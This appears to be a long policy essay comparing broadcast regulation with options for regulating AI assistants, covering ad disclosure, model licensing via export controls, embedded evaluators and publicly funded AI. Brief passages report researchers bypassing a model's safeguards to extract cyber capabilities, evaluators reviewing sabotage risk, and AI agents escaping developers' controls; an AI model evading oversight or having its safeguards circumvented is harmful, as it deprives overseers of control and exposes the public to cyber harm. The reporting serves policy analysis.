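American broadcasters needed a government licence to use a frequency, and most of the rules they followed were conditions of that licence. No American law requires OpenAI or Anthropic to hold a licence for an AI assistant. A broadcasting rule would therefore need a new legal basis to apply to them. It would usually also need a new way to detect violations, because only the user sees an assistant's answers.

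### Legal grounds other than scarcity

The Supreme Court based *Red Lion* on a shortage of frequencies. AI assistants do not interfere with each other as stations do. Advanced chips are scarce and expensive, but so were printing presses, and the Court still rejected a right of reply in newspapers. It also declined to treat the internet like broadcasting in 1997, when it struck down most of a law against indecent material online.

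Even in radio, the scarcity of frequencies was partly a convenient assumption. The historian Richard R. John writes that people in the 1920s took it for granted, and that the Roosevelt administration cared more about having broadcasters' support than about whether frequencies were scarce.

*Social Media Regulation in the Public Interest* (Samples and Matzko, 2020) lists three other grounds for regulating a medium that the media scholar Philip Napoli found in past court decisions: it uses a public resource, it is unusually pervasive, or it is "ancillary" to something the government already regulates. None fits AI assistants well. The Court accepted pervasiveness in 1978 because a radio programme could surprise a child at home, whereas an assistant answers when someone asks it a question. Cable television was ancillary to broadcasting because it carried broadcasters' programmes. AI companies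 trained their models on text that the public wrote, but so far that gives the public more of a moral claim on them than a legal one.

Ordinary law offers better grounds for regulating commercial AI. American courts give advertising less protection than other speech, so the government can ban misleading advertisements and require factual disclosures. Courts have also upheld some rules for companies that control what reaches their customers. In 1997 the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring cable companies to carry local television stations, because a cable company controlled which channels its subscribers received. A rule about whether software can break into a power station's computers need not restrict anyone's opinions.

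How far the First Amendment protects AI is still unsettled. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide declined to hold, at that early stage of the case, that a chatbot's output was speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it unclear whether a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are speech. He argues that any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections anyway.

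### Showing who paid

A disclosure rule for AI would require a company to label advertisements, name the advertiser and say when a payment has affected an answer. The American duty to identify sponsors applies to broadcasters and cable operators, but several other laws require some of the same disclosures.

| Law | What it requires | Difficulty with AI assistants |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Companies must not deceive consumers, for example by disguising advertisements | The commission has to prove deception case by case |
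| California's bot law (2018) | A company must not pass off a bot as a person to sell something | Users of ChatGPT already know it is a machine |
| Utah's law on mental-health chatbots (2025) | These chatbots must label advertisements and disclose sponsors | General assistants probably fall outside it |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Companies must disclose payment for a higher place in search results | An answer may not count as search results |
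| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms must label each advertisement and show who paid for it | Lawmakers wrote it for services that display other people's content |

The EU's AI Act also bans manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It probably wouldn't ban steering someone towards an overpriced pair of shoes.

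The first of these laws may be the most useful for now. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat a secret breach of OpenAI's promise of answer independence as deception, which makes a voluntary promise partly enforceable. But OpenAI can change the promise, and the FTC would first have to discover a breach.

When an advertisement is separate from the answer, anyone can check its label with a screenshot. Paid influence inside an answer is much harder to prove. Wu and Bao suggest that companies mark any sponsored text they feed into a model and record which sources contributed to each part of the answer. An auditor could then trace a recommendation to a payment. This would not catch a preference the model learned in training, because there would be no sponsored text to trace.

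Outsiders without those records could ask the same question from many accounts and locations. Brands that appear in only some of the answers may be advertisements. But as Wu and Bao acknowledge, this works only if different accounts receive different advertisements. If a sponsor paid to reach everyone, its name would appear every time and look like honest advice. They also consider having a second, advertisement-free model rewrite the answer without the promotional parts, but doubt that it could distinguish paid recommendations from genuine ones.

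Testers would also need a lot of answers. Suppose they ask for advice on running shoes 400 times before a shoe company starts paying and 400 times afterwards. If the share of answers that mention the company rises from 20 to 30 per cent, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in a thousand tests. A rise from 20 to 22 per cent could easily be due to chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise that small, they would need about 6,500 answers from each period. Even then, the AI company could attribute the rise to a model update made in the meantime.

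Paid influence should be easier to police in AI than it was in radio. Disc jockeys took payola in cash, but an AI company that sells influence to thousands of advertisers needs contracts, invoices and software to deliver it. A law could require companies to keep those records and let an inspector run the model with the sponsored material switched off. Without that access, a disclosure rule would probably work about as well as it did in broadcasting, where honest companies complied and the FCC rarely caught the others.

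### A general duty to serve the public

A general duty would require an AI company to benefit the public without saying how. OpenAI has already given itself a mission of this kind. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes it as "ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity". AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. This mission doesn't help decide whether ChatGPT should carry advertisements, because a director could say that they benefit humanity by paying for free access or that they harm it by corrupting advice.

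A broadcaster at least had to apply to renew its license every few years. AI companies have no equivalent, so supporters of a general duty have looked for something else the government could withhold. Samples and Matzko describe a proposal from a committee at the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, which wanted internet companies to meet public interest requirements in return for protection under Section 230, the law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. The same condition would give the government less leverage over AI companies, because a model's answers are at least partly the company's own words, and Section 230 may not protect them anyway.

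Samples and Matzko oppose reviving the public interest standard, and one of their cases shows how easily a broadcaster's enemies could use it. Bob Shuler, a Methodist preacher, used his church's radio station, KGEF, to attack corruption in Los Angeles. The district attorney resigned and later went to prison for bribery. The city prosecutor, Lloyd Nix, also resigned under Shuler's attacks. When a local businessman challenged KGEF's licence in 1930, Nix represented him, and the Federal Radio Commission let Nix question witnesses at the hearing. The commission's examiner recommended renewal because other groups used most of the station's airtime. The commissioners refused to renew the licence, partly because Shuler had offended Catholics and stirred up "political distrust and civic discord", and an appeals court upheld their decision. Shuler was often reckless with the facts, but a newspaper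 that printed the same attacks would have faced a libel suit rather than closure.

The best argument for a general duty is that it can cover harms nobody has written a rule about. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) give two examples, loss of skills and addiction, which may both come from relying too much on AI assistants. They searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found only ten on threats to cognition and mental health. They see no economic incentive for companies to encourage less use of their products, and they call for regulation.

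The FCC's record suggests that a vague duty would not supply that incentive either. In 2025, California adopted a narrower rule that required operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Nobody knows yet whether the reminders help, but an inspector can check that they appear on schedule.

### How the US government took control of model releases

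Licensing would require a company to get permission before releasing a model. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that appeared to rule this out. Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which AI systems are "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may help the government choose those partners. The order calls this framework voluntary and states that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing. Just Security pointed out that the president could not have required permits anyway without an existing law or a new one from Congress.

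Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force two models off the market. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the department's order barred foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The department's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

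Officials and Anthropic disagree about how serious that concern was. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Officials accused Anthropic of recklessness, and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the workaround opened up the full cyber abilities of the more powerful model. Anthropic denies this. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one attack Fable had demonstrated.

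On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though the filter also refuses more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its models, and computing power to test them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong reason to settle the dispute.

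Other companies noticed the export controls on Anthropic. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and waited until July for approval of a wider release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the controls worked as a threat to every other company. That think tank leans left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion.

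The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, returned to the subject two months later in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). He found that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who could see it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

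These export controls are in some ways stronger than the FCC's. ABC's stations could stay on the air while they fought for their licences, but Anthropic lost its newest product in an evening. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the usual legal basis for such controls, also exempts most decisions from the normal procedures for public comment and court review.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the government was continuing its feud with Anthropic over military uses of AI. The evidence for that motive is weaker than in the ABC case. Amazon's report was real, the controls lasted less than three weeks, and the government then restricted OpenAI too. But because the framework is secret, outsiders can't check whether it treats companies alike. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving early access to one party's national committee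 before an election and withholding it from the other's. The James Madison Institute warns that officials who start by demanding safety measures could later demand changes in what a model may say.

Established companies could also gain, as they did from the Federal Radio Commission's preference for stations with a long record and good equipment. Kristian Stout supports much of the order but makes this objection in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*. A large company can afford staff to work with federal testers for a month, but a new one may not be able to.

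### Licensing what a model can do

The abuses of broadcast licensing do not rule out licensing AI models based on their dangerous capabilities. The FCC judged stations partly by their programmes, so its decisions always touched on speech. A regulator could test whether a model can find an unknown flaw in a bank's software and write a working attack, and the result would not depend on the model's politics. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the June order's benchmark, despite the disclaimer about licensing, is the foundation a workable mandatory system would need.

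A company can follow a threshold only if it knows what it is. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the detailed tests secret but publishing a simpler measure, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the government will review their models. Anthropic has proposed a way to score jailbreaks, the techniques that get round a model's safeguards, based on how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first criterion. Anthropic has an interest in the standard that regulators apply to it, but a published score would at least let others see when the government treats two similar cases differently.

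Even with a precise test, officials can still choose whom to investigate, as the ABC case showed, so procedure matters too. In 1965 the Supreme Court ruled on a Maryland law that barred cinemas from showing a film until state censors had approved it. The Court held that a censor must decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and get a prompt ruling from a court. A licensing law for AI could copy those three requirements whether or not models count as speech. The Center for American Progress wants public disclosure and court review of any restriction, and perhaps a power for Congress to overturn it. The AI developer Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

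Congress should also limit the conditions of such a licence to the danger that justifies it. If the office that tests for cyberattacks could also judge a company's advertisements or its AI's answers about elections, it would have the FCC's power over speech and could punish companies much faster than the FCC can. Advertising rules would therefore be safer with a separate agency.

Licensing also works only on models that a company keeps on its own servers, as Anthropic does. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so the government could stop a company from releasing one but could not recall the copies afterwards. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating these models at all.

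### Inspectors inside the companies

Outside inspection would require a company to show outsiders how it trains and tests its models. The leading companies already do some of this voluntarily. OpenAI has supported independent tests before release since GPT-4. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has also checked companies' arguments about safety. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text so it could comment on what the public version left out. Two months later METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, and said it expected the company to revise the public report.

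Late in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let independent evaluators work inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

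These terms are better than the American broadcasters' own inspection scheme because METR can tell the public what it finds. Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but bank examiners work for the government and can order a bank to change. METR has no such power, and its access depends on an agreement that Anthropic can presumably decline to renew. A struggling company would have the most to hide and the most reason to end the agreement.

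The evaluators also focus on dangers such as sabotage and cyberattacks. Someone with the same access could check OpenAI's promise about advertising by reading the criteria it uses to reward ChatGPT's answers in training and seeing whether they changed after it began selling ads.

After AI agents escaped their developers' controls in several cases, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, said that companies' voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting with a power to investigate. A 2025 California law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. A bill in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require independent audits of frontier models, according to Tech Policy Press. Such a law would need to say what auditors must check, or audits could become a formality, as the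 stations' quarterly programme lists did.

### Access for competitors

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, would start with competition. In Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), he draws on the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which made local telephone companies open their networks to rivals. He thinks Congress was right to focus on the points where one company could shut out others rather than try to predict the technology. Before 1996, the main one was the wire into a customer's home. In AI, he thinks one company could shut out others at four layers: chips, cloud computing, models, and applications.

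Wheeler proposes two steps under an expert agency. First, companies that control an essential layer would have to offer access to it on fair and equal terms, subject to security and safety limits. For example, a cloud company could not refuse to serve a rival model developer, and a phone maker could not choose default settings that favour its own assistant. Then the agency would oversee safety, civil rights and consumer protection. Wheeler thinks the second step is impossible without the first, because nobody can audit a system they cannot see or test. METR's reviews suggest otherwise, since METR examined models that Anthropic does not open to competitors on equal terms, so the steps could probably happen in either order.

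The 1996 Act is mixed evidence for the plan. The FCC carried out more than 100 rulemakings and other actions under it, but Wheeler concedes that "scale won" and that much of the old AT&T merged back together. The telephone companies fought the access rules in court for years, and by 2005 the FCC had dropped some of the most important ones. A single order to break up a company may be easier to enforce than a continuing duty to share. John recounts that the FCC made NBC sell one of its two networks, which became ABC, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1943. The buyer did not have to negotiate access with NBC every year.

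It is also unclear which AI layer most needs the rule. Wheeler thinks models are becoming interchangeable and less profitable, and he expects companies to seek control over applications instead. If an assistant's memory keeps users from leaving when advertising annoys them, a right to move saved conversations to another assistant might help them more than equal access to chips would. EU data protection law already gives people a right to move data they have provided from one service to another, though probably not what the company has inferred from it.

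### Children and sensitive conversations

American law limits the minutes of advertising in each hour of children's television. Chatbots don't run programs by the hour, so the simplest equivalent is a ban on showing advertisements to minors or next to conversations about certain subjects. OpenAI already has such a rule for ChatGPT. Making it law would stop the company from relaxing it as advertising revenue grows.

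Existing laws cover only part of this. American companies need a parent's consent to collect personal data from children under 13, but that rule does not protect teenagers. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they make money from companion chatbots and how they limit harm to children. The EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from using profiles to target advertisements at minors, or at anyone based on data about health, religion or politics. This ban may not cover an assistant that chooses advertisements using only the current conversation. If a user mentions feeling depressed and then sees an advertisement for a therapy app, the company could argue that it matched the advertisement to the topic without profiling the user. Utah's law closes this gap for mental-health chatbots by barring them from choosing advertisements for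 other products based on what users tell them.

A ban also depends on knowing who is a child. If ten million teenagers used an assistant and its software misclassified 5 per cent of them as adults, half a million would still see advertisements. Checking identity documents would reduce the errors but require everyone to give the company more personal information. Treating every user of uncertain age as a child would hide advertisements from many adults, and American courts might object if the law required it. In 2001 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts ban on outdoor cigar advertisements near schools, partly because it kept too much information from adults.

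Such a ban would still be among the easier AI rules to enforce. A regulator could open test accounts that behave like 14-year-olds, hold a thousand conversations about homework and eating disorders, and count the advertisements. The law could set an acceptable error rate. But the ban might leave teenagers with a worse service. In Britain, restrictions on junk food advertising made ITV's children's programmes even less profitable. An AI company that earns nothing from teenagers would have a reason to give them fewer messages or a weaker model, unless somebody else paid for a better one.

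## Could publicly funded AI do what public broadcasters did?

A government could pay for a good assistant without advertisements, for teenagers or for everyone, much as public money helped to create *Sesame Street*. Public AI means models or services funded and governed for public purposes instead of profit. The term covers public models, which anyone can download and adapt; public computing capacity, which researchers and small companies can use for their own models; and free public assistants, which anyone can open on a phone. Of these, only an assistant reaches the public directly, as a broadcaster does. After a public model is released, somebody still has to pay to run it before the public can use it.

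### What exists in 2026

Switzerland has the best-known public model, Apertus. Researchers at two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025. They published its training data and code as well as its weights. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, estimate that the computing would have cost between $36 million and $100 million at commercial rates. The low figure covers only the final training run, at $6 an hour per chip. The high figure also includes earlier experiments and assumes $10 an hour. The wider Swiss AI Initiative has 20 million francs for 2025 to 2028, according to the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*.

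Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that people downloaded Apertus more than four million times in its first year, but its team knew of only about 70 outside projects using it. The canton of Ticino translates government documents with it. The supercomputing centre CSCS (2026) reported that a news site in Basel uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves.

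OpenEuroLLM, the EU's largest project of this kind, has more than 10 million hours of chip time on four public supercomputers, according to Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) in *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public*. They call its models "unremarkable" so far compared with the best open-weight models, though one of the paper's authors receives funding from the project.

Other programmes share computing power among many users. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot in January 2024 that gives researchers time on federal supercomputers and on machines contributed by companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. California's 2025 law on reporting safety incidents also created CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster that depends on funding from the legislature. The European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund in 2025 for "gigafactories" and expects private investors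 to pay part of the cost. Each gigafactory would have about 100,000 advanced chips, compared with the 4,096 used in Apertus's final training run.

South Korea has the most ambitious plan for a public assistant. AI for All, a free service with no limit on use, is due to open on 15 December 2026. At least half of its models must be Korean, and the programme runs through 2030 (Stan, 2026, *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*). The government chose three groups of companies, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, to operate it. It is giving them 512 advanced Nvidia chips and will pay part of their costs from 2027 (Nam, 2026, *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*). The arrangement resembles the British Broadcasting Company of 1922, which private manufacturers ran on terms set by a government department.

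Other public assistants are smaller or narrower. The non-profit Public AI Inference Utility lets anyone chat with Apertus for free, and had more than 15,000 users in its first week. Its founders want "a BBC for AI", according to Hugging Face's *Inference Providers documentation*. Current AI, an international partnership, aims to raise $2.5 billion over five years and so far has an experimental chatbot built on Apertus, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. In September 2026, the US government opened a chatbot at America.gov, which it wants to be the main portal for federal services (Washenko, 2026, *There's now an official US government AI chatbot*).

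The leading companies have far more money. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came to about $185 million a day, enough to cover the high estimate of Apertus's computing costs in 13 hours and Current AI's target for a whole year in less than three days. The gap already existed in 2021, when the US government gave $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, the same amount Google spent on DeepMind alone (Chesterman, *Silicon Sovereigns*, 2025). The BBC, by contrast, collects roughly as much from the licence fee as ITV earns from its whole business, so it can compete for the same viewers.

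### The argument for going public

Tan and colleagues argue that open-source AI will not give everyone access unless public institutions support it. Volunteers could write and run earlier open-source software on ordinary computers, but somebody has to pay for the chips that run a large model. Companies also improve their assistants with user feedback that they rarely share. Apertus's researchers first got direct feedback from everyday use in September 2026, when the Swiss company Proton added the model to its assistant (Anchisi (2026), in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*). By then, OpenAI had been collecting such feedback from ChatGPT for almost four years.

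Tan and colleagues therefore want public money to pay for running and improving models as well as training them, and want publicly accountable institutions to host them. Private companies would make commitments on openness and safety.

Critics expect public AI to be slow, badly managed and open to capture by special interests. Tan and colleagues call this a valid concern, but reply that public institutions produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope. They add that a government department need not run public AI, since public money could go to non-profits or to a venture shared by several countries, like the aircraft maker Airbus. Governments already buy a lot of AI, and could attach better conditions to those purchases.

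The examples are weaker than they look, partly because nobody had to choose GPS over a better free rival. Tan and colleagues also cite CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a body that resists capture, but governments have little reason to interfere with particle physics. They have more reason to interfere with an AI assistant, which answers questions about the government itself. The point about purchasing is stronger, because acting on it needs no new budget.

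Their best evidence comes from LAION, a non-profit that trained its models on public supercomputers. One of its audio models had 14 million monthly downloads in January 2026, compared with 6 million for a popular small language model from Meta. Public supercomputers can evidently be used to train popular models, though an audio model is much cheaper to build than a rival to ChatGPT.

### Would people choose it?

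Italy's educational channel Rai Scuola shows that free access does not guarantee an audience. The first version of Apertus scored 69.6 per cent on MMLU, a common knowledge test, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored more than 92 per cent. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 with better models. Sanders and Schneier, who support public AI, suggest that people might still prefer Apertus's answer to GPT-5's a third of the time. This is a rough guess based on how people rated other pairs of models, because nobody had compared Apertus and GPT-5 directly.

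An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that works with Apertus, told Swissinfo that the first version of the model was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, narrowed the gap. But when Liip, a Zurich agency, tested it for answering citizens' questions, it still went beyond its sources too often. Liip had not yet used it for clients.

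Apertus is better suited to translating between Switzerland's four national languages, especially for an office that does not want to send personal documents to a foreign company. Advertisers tend to neglect small language communities. However, public ownership has not removed other faults. *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (Ibrahim, 2025) reports that Apertus reproduces biases found in large commercial systems.

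South Korea's science minister says that AI for All, the country's public AI service, will be almost 90 per cent as good as some foreign paid services, but it is unclear what that percentage measures (AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026)). The service will have to compete with assistants people already use, since nearly 23 million South Koreans used ChatGPT in February, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *South Korea Promises Free Homegrown AI Chatbot This Year* (2026).

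Quality also depends on computing power. In *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, Nam (2026) bases an estimate on a chip that generates 10,000 tokens, or fragments of words, a second with a medium-sized model. If each user asks four questions a day and receives 500 tokens per answer, and demand peaks at six times the average, 256 chips could serve 18.4 million people a day. On the same assumptions, the 512 chips could serve about 37 million.

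But the government also wants the service to carry out tasks for people. Users will be able to make reservations and payments by messenger, phone call or text (Nam, 2026, *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts*). Such tasks can take many steps, which use more tokens. If each user needed 50,000 tokens a day instead of 2,000, the same chips could serve only about 1.5 million people. The companies would then have to buy more chips, use weaker models or limit a service the government had promised would be unlimited.

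### Would the money last?

None of these projects has the protection of Germany's public broadcasters, which can go to court when a state refuses to pay. The ETH Board's grant ends in 2028. South Korea's programme runs through 2030, but President Lee Jae-myung's single term ends that June, so a new government will decide what follows. The Inference Utility relies on donated chip time and "advertising subsidies", according to Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025), and hopes for state funding later. If it came to depend on advertising, it could face the same conflict as New Zealand's TVNZ.

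A funding freeze would probably hurt a public AI service faster than it hurt the BBC. People still watch old programmes, but a model that goes a year without new training falls well behind its rivals, and the chips it runs on soon become outdated. However, if Switzerland stopped funding Apertus, its public AI model, anyone with a copy could keep using it.

### Could it stay independent?

The scientists who built Apertus work for public universities and kept politicians out of the project. They wrote a charter of eleven articles to guide its answers on controversial questions, then surveyed about 140 Swiss residents, who on average agreed with 97 per cent of it. This agreement is weak evidence of public consent, because most people will agree with broad principles such as privacy. Sanders and Schneier note that citizens may expect more oversight of a public utility. A supervisory board with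 few politicians, like the one Germany's Constitutional Court required for the broadcaster ZDF, could provide that oversight without giving ministers control.

South Korea's assistant is much closer to the government. According to the official announcement, *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year*, the science ministry runs the programme, chose the operators and will help to pay them. Because the companies know who decides on their funding, they could change an answer about the president without a minister ordering it.

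The government could also learn far more about people from an assistant than from a broadcaster. AI for All will detect users' locations and help with their taxes. Lee has suggested paying people a "data dividend" for sharing records of how they use AI. There is no evidence that officials plan to read conversations, but the law should prevent them from doing so.

The operators have commercial interests as well. KT's group includes the fashion retailer Musinsa and the property site Zigbang, and KT plans to offer the assistant on both. Once the assistant can make payments, its operators could profit from steering users towards their partners, even without advertisements.

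Publishing a model's weights and training data helps outsiders check it for political bias. It does not reveal the instructions an operator adds before each conversation, which can change the answers without changing the model. The operator of a public assistant should therefore publish those instructions too.

### A levy on commercial AI

A government could pay for public AI from general taxation, a household charge or a levy on AI companies. The case for a levy is similar to the case for the spectrum fee, since broadcasters profited from public frequencies and AI companies profit from text the public wrote. Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, use the same premise to argue that access to AI should be a civil right.

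A levy on advertising alone would raise little now. In 2019 the campaign group Free Press proposed a 2 per cent tax on online advertising to pay for journalism. That rate would raise $20 million a year from OpenAI's advertising sales of about $1 billion, less than even the low estimate of Apertus's computing costs. A 1 per cent levy on all of OpenAI's revenue would raise about $400 million. If OpenAI reached its target of $100 billion in advertising by 2030, the 2 per cent tax would raise $2 billion, but public AI would then depend on the growth of the advertising it was supposed to help people avoid.

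France tried something similar in television. In 2009 it cut back advertising on its public channels and taxed commercial channels' advertising and telephone companies' revenue. The money went into the general budget, so the public channels still had to rely on the government for their share. A levy for public AI would need to go into its own fund, as the Carnegie Commission wanted for American television in 1967. Countries that tax American companies also risk retaliation. Canada dropped a tax on digital services in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

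### What existing public broadcasters could do

Public broadcasters could teach people about AI without building any. The BBC taught viewers about home computers in 1982 with *The Computer Programme*, and put its name on the BBC Micro, which many British schools bought. A similar series now could show how an AI assistant invents a source or recommends a product because someone has paid for the recommendation. Teaching would probably not be enough alone, since even a "Sponsored" label made no clear difference in the book-buying experiment.

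Broadcasters also want a say in how AI assistants use their news. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 of the assistants' answers to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, most often with the sources. Newer models may do better, and the broadcasters had an interest in the result because they want AI companies to ask permission before using their work.

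If a public broadcaster refuses to let AI assistants use its news, the assistants may turn to worse sources, and people will not get news they have already paid for. The broadcaster could instead allow use on condition that the assistant names and links to the source, corrects errors and shows no advertisements beside the answer. Charging AI companies would bring in money that ministers do not control, but would also give the broadcaster a reason to avoid offending them. In South Korea, the Korea Educational Broadcasting System, a public broadcaster, has gone further by joining the group of an AI provider, KT.

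### Cheap alternatives

In 1969 poor American children had no other programme like *Sesame Street*, whereas anyone with a phone can now use ChatGPT for free. Commercial prices are falling quickly, and companies give away open-weight models that are better than Apertus. The team behind SEA-LION, Singapore's public model for South-East Asian languages, trained its first versions from scratch but later mostly adapted open-weight models from Google and Alibaba. Other governments could also adapt existing models, or buy access for people who need it, as Estonia did when it arranged for secondary-school pupils to use ChatGPT.

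A free state-backed service might also discourage local companies. Naver, which runs South Korea's largest mobile platform and already offers free AI, stayed out of AI for All, reportedly because it expected limited returns.

Tan and colleagues reply that what is available today may not last. They cite reports that Meta is moving away from open models, and Alibaba's decision in April 2026 to end free access to its coding tool. But a government would run out of new models to adapt only if many companies stopped releasing open ones. Crowcroft and colleagues expect companies to restrict access as energy and network capacity run short. However, they estimate demand by assuming that each phone sends 60 requests a second at peak times, which seems far too high. Free access has also grown so far.

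Researchers need a model's training data to understand why it behaves as it does, but open-weight models do not usually include it. AI Singapore based one version of SEA-LION on Apertus because Apertus's training data is available. Non-profits can supply such models too. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes the data for its OLMo models, one of which outscored the first version of Apertus despite being less than half its size. But the institute depends on Google and Nvidia for computing power. A public supercomputer could end that dependence, probably for much less than it would cost to run a chatbot for a whole country.
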